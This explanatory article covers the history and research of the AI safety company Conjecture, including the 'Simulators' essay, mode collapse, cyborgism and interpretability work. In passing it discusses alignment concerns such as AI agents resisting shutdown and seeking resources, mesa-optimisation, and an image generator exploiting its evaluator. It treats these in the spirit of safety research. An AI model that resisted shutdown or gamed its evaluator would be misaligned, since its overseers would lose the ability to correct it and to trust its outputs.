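# Conjecture's shift from simulator research to cognitive emulation

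## What was Conjecture, and what was it set up to do?

Conjecture was a London company that worked on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it and announced it in April 2022. In its first year it had two main lines of research. Some staff described language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, as simulators that can continue a text in the manner of many different characters. Others studied what happens inside these models. In February 2023 the company published a different plan, cognitive emulation, which meant building AI from bounded components that follow the steps of human reasoning. Its leaders also campaigned for governments to restrain the most powerful AI systems. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction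 from AI.

### Language models, alignment and interpretability

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network trained to give probabilities for the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word.

Developers train the network on passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. At every position in a passage, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "She put the kettle" is followed by "on", a network that gave "on" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7 (in natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. An automatic procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over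 billions of tokens. Learning spelling and grammar lowers the penalty, but to predict the next move in a chess record or the next line of a proof, the network also has to learn something about chess or mathematics.

Once training ends, the same network can generate text. It gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A language model that has had only this training is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions, since many of the documents it learned from were exam papers. Companies turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This often involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer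 they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until the second network scores its answers highly. Conjecture's founders came to the subject by building base models, and the company's best-known essay, "Simulators", was mainly about base models.

Alignment means getting an AI system to want what its makers or users want. Developers don't write goals into a neural network by hand. They train it by rewarding its behaviour on examples, and several different goals might produce the same good behaviour on those examples but different behaviour later. Researchers who expect AI to match people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and then exceed them (superintelligence) fear that a system with the wrong goals could by then be impossible to correct. Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. This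 is hard because an automatic procedure sets the network's parameters, so a developer can read every one of them without knowing what any of them is for.

### From EleutherAI to a company

Leahy and Black had already built language models together at EleutherAI, a volunteer group they started with Leo Gao in July 2020 that met on the chat platform Discord. Leahy said in *When hackers take on AI*, an episode of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, that it began as a hobby project during the pandemic. OpenAI had just built GPT-3, then the most capable language model, and outsiders could use it only on OpenAI's terms. The volunteers wanted an equivalent that anyone could download and study. They released GPT-J, with six billion parameters, in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX, with twenty billion, in February 2022. Each was the largest open model of its kind when it appeared. Leahy had also partly replicated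 GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on his own as a student in 2019. Alfour had instead run Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

Accounts differ on when Conjecture began. *Our Story*, a history on the company's website, gives the date as March 2022. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), by the anonymous group Omega, says the company was founded in late 2021 with a team of four. The founders said in April 2022 that the company had been in the making for close to a year, so the two dates probably mark different steps in the same process. Most of the growth came in 2022, and Omega counted at least 22 employees by June 2023. The early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni, along with researchers who had worked independently, such as Adam Shimi.

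Conjecture's founders thought alignment research needed an organisation with managers and controlled information, which EleutherAI, a volunteer group open to anyone, could not provide however much computing power it had. Several AI laboratories already had safety teams, but the founders said that joining one would have meant giving up part of their own agenda. A newcomer would have struggled to get an existing team to work on a new way of thinking about GPT models. The simulator idea was therefore one of the reasons for having a separate company, which makes it more surprising that the company later dropped it so quickly.

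### Why a for-profit company

Most organisations that worked only on AI safety in 2022 were funded by grants. Conjecture (2022) announced at its founding that it would rely on venture capital and product sales instead. Its stated reasons were that investment would let it grow quickly while remaining free to choose its research, and that a wide appeal to investors would let the founders pick those who supported the mission, and so offer researchers several years of security.

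The founders were blunter when readers questioned them that month. They had wanted at least ten million dollars at once, while the charitable funders of AI safety usually gave small or medium grants and attached more conditions than venture capitalists did. Within five years, they wanted to be able to spend a billion dollars on many small teams, each trying its own approach to solving alignment. They also said the strategy would change if the large charitable funders offered 200 million dollars a year for alignment work.

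Conjecture's first investors included Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub; Daniel Gross, who had co-founded a startup accelerator; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, co-founder of Tezos; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Omega put the total investment for 2022 at roughly ten million dollars.

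The company had not yet decided what to sell. In replies under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the copy of its announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong, Leahy mentioned access to useful models, interpretability tools and complete software services as possibilities. The company planned for separate teams to build products on its own models, so that commercial work would take few people away from research. The founders thought they could make money without pushing the frontier of what AI could do, because existing models already had more uses than anyone had exploited.

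Readers immediately saw the danger in this, since a company that trains large models and needs revenue has a motive to make its models more capable, and may speed up the race it was founded to make safer. One reader pointed out that Conjecture's website described it as an artificial general intelligence company; the founders conceded that the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. Their main protection against commercial pressure was their control of the company. They held a supermajority of the voting shares, and Leahy held the only board seat and would have a triple vote if the board grew.

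That arrangement protected the research from the investors, but it left nobody able to overrule the founders. When asked what would keep the company on the side of humanity if it succeeded, Leahy said that no reliable mechanism existed to guarantee this and pointed to how he had acted so far. Fourteen months later, Omega found no clear plan for balancing profit against safety and proposed that voting power move to an independent board once the company passed a certain valuation. This would have taken away the founders' control, which they had told investors they never meant to give up.

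### Three opening directions

Conjecture's founders expected AGI soon. They also broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger networks with more data and computing power will keep gaining abilities, perhaps up to general intelligence. They therefore thought that the first AGI would probably resemble existing systems and that alignment research should start from those systems, an approach called prosaic alignment. Among groups taking this approach, Conjecture placed itself closest to Redwood Research, a California nonprofit. It shared an interest in interpretability with the AI company Anthropic but planned to do more conceptual work.

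The announcement listed three research directions, the first of which was new frames for reasoning about large language models. The central proposal in this direction was to treat GPT-like models as simulators of many coherent processes in text, which Conjecture called simulacra. Much earlier thinking about alignment had pictured AI as an agent with goals. Conjecture said the new frame might raise different questions about alignment and help researchers predict how language models would change as they grew and how they would affect the development of AGI.

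Second, Conjecture's staff wanted interpretability insights that would still hold in models with many billions of parameters. Chris Olah, then the best-known researcher in the field, had traced small groups of connected neurons, or circuits, and worked out what each did, but tracing them one at a time looked hopeless at that scale. Conjecture's staff suggested finding and editing where a model stores a fact, having one language model label the neurons of another, and studying the general procedure a model uses to learn a new task from a few examples in its input. They hoped the results would help put alignment proposals into practice and restate some of the conceptual problems in concrete terms.

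The third direction, the history and philosophy of alignment, was more unusual for a venture-backed startup. Shimi and others would map the existing approaches, translate between them and look for ideas that researchers had abandoned too early. Shimi also ran an incubator, Refine, to produce new conceptual researchers with their own agendas. Refine lasted through 2022, and Omega concluded from Shimi's retrospective that it had not met its goals.

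*Our Story*, written after the turn to cognitive emulation, describes the company's original purpose differently. It says the founders had always believed that the core problem of advanced AI was control, meaning knowing what a system can and cannot do and having it do exactly what it is told. The 2022 announcement is about alignment throughout and mentions control only when discussing the founders' control of the company. Leahy and his colleagues may well have held the later view from the start, but they did not express it in the announcement.

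### The infohazard policy

Conjecture made secrecy the default, whereas EleutherAI had published its models and talked in public. Conjecture used "infohazard" to mean information that would speed up the arrival of AGI if it spread, and Leahy thought serious alignment work would almost certainly produce some. A model that does what people want is also more useful, so progress on alignment can remove an obstacle to progress in general. Leahy added that EleutherAI had never released everything it had, and that the default was meant to make people decide before they shared something, since nobody can take information back.

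Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, classed every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. A private project was open to particular groups, such as the whole company or another research organisation. Anyone could hear about a public project, though staff were still to use discretion. The working rule was "need to know", and ideally staff outside the secret projects would not know how many existed. If someone asked directly, staff were to admit that they were keeping something back and explain why.

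Conjecture used a probability argument to justify limiting what its employees could share with each other. If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nothing leaks is *pⁿ*. For thirty people, that is 74% when *p* is 0.99, 21% when it is 0.95, and 4% when it is 0.90. For five people, it is 77% when *p* is 0.95. In practice the probabilities aren't independent, since one careless conversation can make another more likely, but secrets shared with fewer people are still less likely to leak.

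The policy covered only information about AI capabilities, not embarrassing or commercially awkward facts. It applied to code or a new technique for training networks faster, and even to Conjecture's interest in a training technique that others had already published, because outsiders might take that interest as a sign that the technique was worth trying. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities had to start as secret. A private project could become public only if all its members agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Candidates for that group included the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

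Leahy was the infohazard coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Staff signed nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who intentionally leaked information would be dismissed immediately. Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional, but if Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide.

Omega objected in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that the arrangement gave the chief executive even more power than is usual at a technology company. It argued that employees who could not see most of the work could not judge the strategy or tell whether the company was adding to the risk. Under the rules, only the coordinator was sure to see everything, which supports the objection as far as formal access goes. Omega admitted that it was unsure how much the company kept secret in practice. Conjecture argued for publishing the policy on the grounds that organisations with similar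 rules could trust one another with sensitive findings. It later reported that many had praised the policy but none had publicly adopted one like it.

Under the policy, Conjecture chooses which of its research outsiders see. Weak published results do not prove that the unpublished ones were weak, but the company cannot claim credit for work that nobody else has seen. This problem came up within days of the launch, when a reader asked whether, and how, interpretability tools for 2022 models would carry over to more general systems. The founders replied that they expected the tools to carry over, but that explaining why might itself be an infohazard.

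## What did the "Simulators" essay claim?

Janus, a pseudonymous author who then worked at Conjecture, published "Simulators" on LessWrong in September 2022. Janus asked what a language model would become if developers kept training it until it predicted text far better than GPT-3. Alignment theorists had long asked the equivalent question about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding the results of its actions, and had answered that it would become an agent that pursues a goal with ever greater skill. Hardly anyone had thought through the question for systems trained to predict, although by 2022 these were the most versatile AI systems.

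Janus reasoned that the network can keep reducing its prediction error only if it learns every regularity that helps to predict text, including those of common sense, planning and argument. At the limit, such a system could hold a conversation, or simulate a conversation with any person, real or fictional, whom the training text describes well enough. Progress might stop earlier if some predictions are too hard for current networks at any size, or if text contains too little information, but Janus saw too little evidence of either to rely on it.

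### Why "agent", "oracle" and "tool" fit badly

Alignment researchers already had names for the kinds of advanced AI they imagined, and Janus considered whether several of them fit GPT. Janus uses "GPT" to mean any base model that is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

Janus's essay "Simulators" argued that GPT is distinct from the agents that appear in its output. An agent acts to bring about some outcome. In reinforcement learning, the trained network and the agent whose behaviour one sees are normally the same thing. Given a prompt about a desperate smuggler, GPT-3 would write out the smuggler's plans for the route and the bribes, which looks like agency. But it would also write the customs officer who catches the smuggler, and it could write both in one scene. The characters vanish when the scene changes, and the network does nothing to preserve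 them.

Janus thought that describing GPT as an agent whose only goal is to play roles well led to bad predictions. An agent that valued accurate prediction would steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict and would resist being switched off, since it can't predict anything afterwards. Training doesn't encourage a language model to do either, because the model generates no text while it trains. Janus contrasted this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. One such system, trained on anime pictures, always drew characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw convincingly. It could do this because the image-making network had control over what the other network would judge.

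An oracle is a system built to give true answers. GPT's training instead rewards predictions that match the text, whether or not the text is true, and a network that produced only true statements would be bad at predicting fiction or rumour. Since the training does not reward correct answers, or even answering, Janus concluded that a question-and-answer test measures how well the network performs with one prompt, and that it may perform far better with another. The essay cites experiments in which a prompt written as Python code raised accuracy at sorting lists by 400%, with no change to the network.

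"Tool" suggests a system built for one task, such as Google Maps, but developers trained GPT only for prediction. Janus found the closest existing term, behaviour cloning, too narrow. It means training a system to copy a demonstrator, whereas GPT learns from the writing of millions of people and can continue texts that none of them would have written. In support, Janus claimed that the Decision Transformer, a network that learns games and control tasks by predicting recorded play, could match the best results after training on random moves. A researcher who had run that test replied under the essay that the system trained only on random data reached 4% of the performance it reached with expert data. This example therefore did not show that a predictor can generalise beyond its sources, though it may be able to.

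### A law and the things that obey it

Janus proposed the name "simulator" for the missing category, which covers any model trained to predict data such as text, pixels or the states of a game. The essay's central comparison is with the laws of physics, which describe how one state of the world leads to the next. These laws apply equally to rocks, thunderstorms and people, and they have no goals, even though people do. Similarly, the trained network is a rule that uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token. As software applies the rule repeatedly, the text develops, and the characters in it, called simulacra, may talk, plan and make mistakes.

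Separating the rule from the characters it produces makes it clear whose behaviour a claim is about. When GPT-3 failed an exam question, people said that GPT-3 did not know the answer. On Janus's view, they had tested one character, called up by one prompt, and a different prompt might have called up a better student. On this view, their conclusion was like saying that the laws of physics don't know the answer when a student gets a question wrong. Questions such as "Is GPT an agent?" have no single answer until it is clear whether they are about the rule or a character.

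Janus acknowledged that the analogy with physics fails in one respect. A physical state contains everything that determines what happens next, but a page of text gives only partial evidence about who wrote it. A predictor therefore has to assign probabilities to the possible writers and update them as the text continues.

A small calculation shows what this involves. All its numbers are invented. A text contains questions and answers, and from its opening lines an ideal predictor gives probability 0.6 that the speaker answering is a careful expert and 0.4 that the speaker is careless. The expert is right 95% of the time and the careless speaker 50% of the time. The probability that the next answer is right is

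0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The speaker then writes a sloppy sentence, of a sort that the careless speaker produces with probability 0.4 and the expert with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each speaker's weight by the probability of the new evidence and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The expert's weight becomes

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.22 ≈ 0.27,

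and the probability that the next answer is right falls to 0.27 × 0.95 + 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.62. The predictor holds exactly as much information about the subject as before. Only its estimate of who is speaking has changed.

The same arithmetic applies when the predictor generates the text, because each token it produces becomes evidence for the next. If the expert's weight starts again at 0.6, one wrong answer cuts it to 0.13 and lowers the chance that the next answer is right to 0.56, while one right answer raises that chance to 0.83. A base model that happens to make a mistake early in a text is therefore likely to keep making mistakes, as a person who makes such mistakes would.

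### Any goal, and none of its own

From this picture Janus derived the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. It builds on the older orthogonality thesis, a standard premise in alignment theory, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If such agents are possible and their behaviour is predictable, a good predictor can predict all of them. It can also predict things without goals, such as the weather.

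The main fear in alignment theory is that agents with almost any goal will find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Janus argued that prediction training does not encourage this, because it scores each prediction against the token that actually followed and ignores the consequences of making the prediction. This gives the network no incentive to protect the characters it produces or to stop a user from ending the text, and the user can rewrite the prompt that defines the character. Janus hoped this would let people run goal-directed processes and end them freely, which is difficult with a conventional agent.

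None of this makes the characters safe. If a character plans a murder and the model's output controls real equipment, someone could die even though the underlying network had no interest in the outcome. Janus therefore split the alignment problem into two questions, whether training really produces a pure predictor, and which simulacra people should call up and how to specify them. The obvious way to specify them is with a prompt, but this is harder than it looks. One idea was to have a future model continue a document presented as an article from the far future explaining how humanity solved alignment. Janus doubted that this would work with a model of limited power, because a finished article presents its result in a very different order from the steps that lead to discovery, and thought it would be better to simulate the research. Commenters added that nearly every passage dated 2040 in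 the training text is science fiction, so a good predictor would continue the prompt with more science fiction.

Janus wrote that the argument holds only if the network ends up doing what its training rewarded, which alignment researchers call inner alignment. The essay leaves open how anyone would test for that. In a footnote, Janus also conceded that training is not purely short-sighted, because it adjusts the computation at each position in a transformer to help with predictions at later positions too. The network may therefore do some work in advance for later tokens. Training still does not reward it for influencing which tokens arrive, because the passage is already written.

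### Does predicting mean simulating?

The best-known objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky the following April. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Its example is a web page that lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The page's writer could simply pick the primes and multiply them, but a system that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, and no known practical method can do that for large numbers. Similarly, the writer of a scientific paper's results section only had to report what the experiment found, while a predictor has to foresee it. People may also spend days on a text that a language model must predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

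Predicting text, including its mistakes, can thus require more ability than its author had. An actress who knows a man well enough to guess his errors and make them on stage need not be error-prone herself. Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators, and that it would be surprising if they came to think like humans.

The two writers barely disagree about ability. Under Janus's thesis, a simulator can be far more capable than any character it produces. The calculation above assumes this too, because a predictor can only put the expert's 95% on the right answer if it can work out which answer is right. Several reviewers also thought Yudkowsky's post proved less than its title claimed. The argument establishes that the training task keeps rewarding improvement past human level. One reviewer observed that the same is true of chess and of computing the digits of pi, and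 that the existence of a perfect score nobody reaches is little evidence of what a particular network has learned. In the discussion, Yudkowsky fell back on the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to solve the task.

The disagreement is over what happens inside the network. The word "simulator" suggests that a language model contains something like a person, plus a smaller mechanism for choosing which person to be. Yudkowsky thought that working out exactly who is speaking was harder than being that person. He pointed out that a mind doesn't have to become like a flint handaxe to predict how one will chip.

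A later critic on LessWrong made this point against the essay using a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a page gives a hash and then the text it came from. The writer had the text first, computed the hash and pasted the two in the opposite order. Stepping through the writer's actions in order doesn't help a network predict the text, because the first step requires that text. A network is probably solving such problems, and hard arithmetic, rather than re-enacting an author.

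Defenders replied that Janus had not made the claim being criticized. They said the simulation is the repeated sampling, in which the text is the state and the network supplies the rule for moving to the next state. One of them compared it with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather system that learned from past records how weather develops, instead of computing the physics of the atmosphere cell by cell as conventional forecasting models do. This seems the right reading of the essay, but it means we can infer less about safety from the term "simulator". The term accurately describes sampling, but it is compatible with almost any mechanism inside the network, including one that plans. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that people who dismiss AI as mere next-token prediction confuse the task with the thing that performs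 it.

Two months after the essay, Janus and Nicholas Kees, a colleague at Conjecture, turned to how the network works internally. *Searching for Search* (Kees and Janus, 2022) examines mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a trained network runs an optimisation process of its own. An earlier definition called a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A network that did this could have a goal, which would contradict the claim that the simulator has none.

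*Searching for Search* could not specify precisely what to look for inside a neural network. A chess program generates moves and evaluates each one, so its search is easy to see. People rarely work like that. A strong player may look for threats that every good plan must deal with, and so discard most possible plans without considering them. If a neural network searches in a comparable way, a researcher who looks inside it for a list of candidate answers will not find one. *Searching for Search* also gives reasons why transformers might not search much. They have a fixed number of layers, so they can take only a limited number of steps per token. A later layer also cannot reuse a procedure stored in an earlier one, so it has to learn its own copy.

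The available tools were not good enough to settle it either. Researchers had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts such as king safety in the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero. But a successful probe may be detecting something that only correlates with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board. Kees and Janus wanted tools that record a lot at once, so that researchers would not have to decide in advance which question to ask. They admitted that they were still confused, and the post contains no experiment. A collaborator from their time at Conjecture later continued the project as *Understanding Search in Transformers*, using small networks trained on spatial tasks.

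### Does post-training turn a simulator into something else?

The argument about incentives assumes a base model, but in post-training, developers often score text that the model itself generated. Janus knew this mattered and investigated it in November 2022.

Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, davinci gave varied replies, while text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often giving each token more than 99% probability. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. This bias persisted when the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, but mostly went away when the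 prompt imitated a Python session.

Janus called this mode collapse, after a fault in which an image-making network produces the same few pictures over and over. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of possible next tokens, did not fix it. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense that still kept returning to the same opinion. Editing the text did not help much either. When Janus inserted a clause about people who naively take shadows for substance into the reply about bugs, the model still returned to the same final sentence, word for word. A base model's continuations of a prompt diverge, but these converged on the same result from many starting points, as the behaviour of something with a goal does. Janus wrote that the model was "not an engine for rendering consistent worlds anymore".

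The original title wrongly attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Within two weeks Janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reporting that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and apologising for having spread the assumption. The correction removed the explanation for the observations but did not invalidate them. Readers then found, in OpenAI's own description, that the company had trained the model to imitate text written by people and model outputs that human raters had given the top mark. One OpenAI researcher said that these outputs came mostly from models that had already had further training, so the habits might have originated with RLHF and passed to text-davinci-002 by imitation.

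A proper test became possible with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, as Scale explained in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Conjecture staff reran some of the prompts and published the results in March 2023 as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, and over four prompts the base model did not consistently have higher entropy. They also repeated one of Janus's stranger examples, a story about a lawyer hired by an AI, in which the lawyer kept walking out just as the story got started. Davinci, which had no instruction training, had the lawyer leave in six of ten attempts. However, they ran it at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

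Others who worked with these models every day were not persuaded. One reader answered that entropy at each token is the wrong measure. Paul Christiano had told Janus about an OpenAI model that its developers had pushed too hard towards cheerful text, until every story ended at a wedding party, however it began. Such a model may have many likely next words at each step even though its stories all end the same way. The Conjecture staff had tried to measure similarity between whole texts, but gave up because the measure rated obviously similar answers as far apart. They also acknowledged OpenAI's report that GPT-4 became less calibrated after RLHF. The loss of variety is now widely recognized, and *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, attributes to it the sameness of much AI prose and the trouble some assistants have writing poems that don't rhyme. The early experiments leave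 unclear how much each kind of post-training contributes.

There is a reply on behalf of the simulator framing, and it is mathematical. In RLHF, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the base model gives to a text *x*, *r*(*x*) its reward, and *β* the weight of the penalty. The best possible result of such training gives each text a probability proportional to

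*p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*).

When *β* is 1, this has the form of Bayes' rule, with exp(*r*) as the likelihood of the evidence. RLHF would then do to a base model roughly what a well-chosen prompt does, producing the same simulator conditioned on writing text that people like. Janus raised this in the discussion of the essay and also explained why practice differs. Anthropic, for instance, had used a *β* of about 0.001, which is like counting the same piece of evidence a thousand times. Developers also stop training long before it reaches the optimum.

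If the base model is equally likely to give two answers whose rewards differ by 0.005 (again an invented figure), a *β* of 1 makes the higher-reward answer 1.005 times as likely as the other. A *β* of 0.001 makes it about 148 times as likely. So a tiny preference among raters, or a quirk of the network that predicts their ratings, can crowd out nearly every alternative. This weakens the argument in Conjecture's March 2023 post that the penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's, because a penalty with such a small weight may not do so.

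Some researchers now hold a looser version of the reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant users talk to. This keeps Janus's distinction between the network and its characters, but it doesn't rescue the safety argument, which depended on training that never scores the consequences of the model's own output. RLHF scores whole answers after the model has written them, so an early sentence can be rewarded for what it leads to later.

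### Cyborgism

If post-training narrows a simulator, one option is to leave the base model alone and have a person direct it, as *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) proposed. Connor Leahy came up with the name. The essay appeared in February 2023, after Conjecture's leaders had judged the simulator research a poor investment.

OpenAI planned to have AI assistants do more and more alignment research. Kees thought this would require fixing everything that makes base models poor employees. They wander off topic, lose the thread, don't know the date and vary wildly in quality. Each fix is also a step towards a capable autonomous agent, which alignment researchers fear. A person steering the model can instead use these faults, since a system that wanders produces unexpected ideas and one with no fixed position will reason from any premise.

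Janus had built a tool for this called Loom, which generates several continuations of a text, displays them as branches of a tree, and lets the user choose one, edit it and branch again. If Loom offers eight continuations, the user's choice contributes up to three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. By making hundreds of such choices, one every paragraph or so, a user can steer a text almost anywhere without writing much of it. Janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time but sometimes as many as a hundred, and the largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages. Users have little to choose from when a model gives nearly the same reply every time, which explains why Janus preferred base models.

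Kees listed ways the plan could go wrong. It might not help. Researchers who wanted faster AI progress could use the same tools, so secrecy might become necessary. And it is hard to make a system more useful without making it more of an agent. *Cyborgism* gives the example of a missile, whose designers can improve its shape and sights only so far before the best remaining improvement is to let it steer itself. Records of people steering a base model would also make good training data for a system that doesn't need a person to steer it.

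The evidence that cyborgism worked was mostly Janus's own testimony. Janus acknowledged that GPT-3 had been too weak to help much directly with alignment research, but wrote that about six months of intensive use had led to an understanding of how such models behave, and that the ideas in "Simulators" came from that understanding.

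## What did Conjecture's interpretability research find?

While Janus studied language models through the text they produce, other Conjecture staff studied the numbers inside the models and published three main results in the second half of 2022. All three addressed the same problem, which is that people often can't make sense of a single neuron.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron is "on" when its activation is above zero. In a ReLU neuron, the function keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the images or passages that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common.

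Often the examples that activate a neuron fall into several unrelated groups, which is called polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives two cases. A neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers had studied for years, responded to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium responded to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Researchers can't understand a network by labelling its neurons if each label has to cover unrelated things like these.

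The leading explanation in 2022 was superposition, which researchers at Anthropic had demonstrated in very small networks. A network that needs to represent more features, such as "dog nose" or "car wheel", than it has neurons can give each feature a direction in the activation space and let the directions overlap. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along the second direction is cos 120° = −0.5. A ReLU turns that into zero, so the second feature correctly reads as inactive. If the first two are active together, the reading for each drops from 1 to 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once, and it leaves neurons that respond to more than one feature.

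### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues started from the fact that a ReLU network consists of straight pieces. Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two neurons:

A = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) and B = max(0, *x* − *y*).

The output is A + B. Each neuron cuts the plane of possible inputs in two along the line where it switches on, and the two lines make four regions. Inside each region, the output follows a single linear formula.

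| A | B | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | *x* + *y* > 1 and *x* > *y* | 2*x* − 1 |
| on | off | *x* + *y* > 1 and *x* ≤ *y* | *x* + *y* − 1 |
| off | on | *x* + *y* ≤ 1 and *x* > *y* | *x* − *y* |
| off | off | *x* + *y* ≤ 1 and *x* ≤ *y* | 0 |

The input (2, 1) turns both neurons on and gives 3. Scaling it by 0.2 gives (0.4, 0.2), which points in the same direction but turns on only neuron B, so the output, 0.2, comes from a different formula. Much interpretability research assumed that a direction in activation space keeps its meaning at any strength. When Conjecture's staff scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network began to classify the image as a cheetah.

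With *n* neurons in one layer there can be up to 2ⁿ regions, and further layers add boundaries that bend where they cross the earlier ones. The regions are polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. Each has a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. Two neighbouring regions differ in one digit, so the network usually processes inputs from both nearly the same way. Conjecture proposed looking for meaning in groups of neighbouring regions, since a polysemantic direction might pass through several groups with one meaning each.

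To test this, the team clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, a stretch of DNA code or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also worked, which mildly surprised the team because the codes leave out how strongly each neuron fires.

The paper reports that most clusters had one meaning, but it gives no percentage or matching score for neurons, so readers can't tell how far polysemanticity fell. It also notes that any method of grouping sufficiently close activations should find such clusters, which makes the result little evidence for polytopes in particular. In a further test on GPT-2 Small, the team used a standard technique to extract 64 directions from one layer's activations, and these were largely single-meaning as well. That was good news for interpretability but weakened the case for replacing directions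 with polytopes. GPT-2 also uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, which blurs the boundaries between polytopes.

The second prediction was that a network would place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The team measured this in InceptionV1 by counting the digits in which two spline codes differed and dividing by the distance between the activations. This density of boundaries was higher between classes, and the difference grew in later layers. The difference did not appear in an untrained network. It was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but it was small.

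The third prediction held only partly. If boundaries mark where a direction loses its meaning, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. The team found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to zero when they scaled activations down, but when they scaled them up, they found many class changes in places with few boundaries.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The number of regions grows exponentially, and nobody knew how to break a description based on regions into parts that a person could understand separately. Conjecture soon wrote in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that the practical use of polytopes was negligible.

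### Reading the weights

In late 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried a much simpler approach, this time on the weights, or parameters, of language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each block of the network has attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary layer of neurons that processes each token separately. Both use matrices to read from the residual stream and add to it.

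The singular value decomposition splits any matrix *W* into three:

*W* = *USV*ᵀ.

The columns of *U* are perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the columns of *V*. *S* contains the singular values, which are non-negative numbers ordered from largest to smallest. *W* is the sum *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …. Each term measures how much of the input lies along *v*, multiplies that by *s*, and outputs the result along *u*. The first few terms account for the matrix's largest effects.

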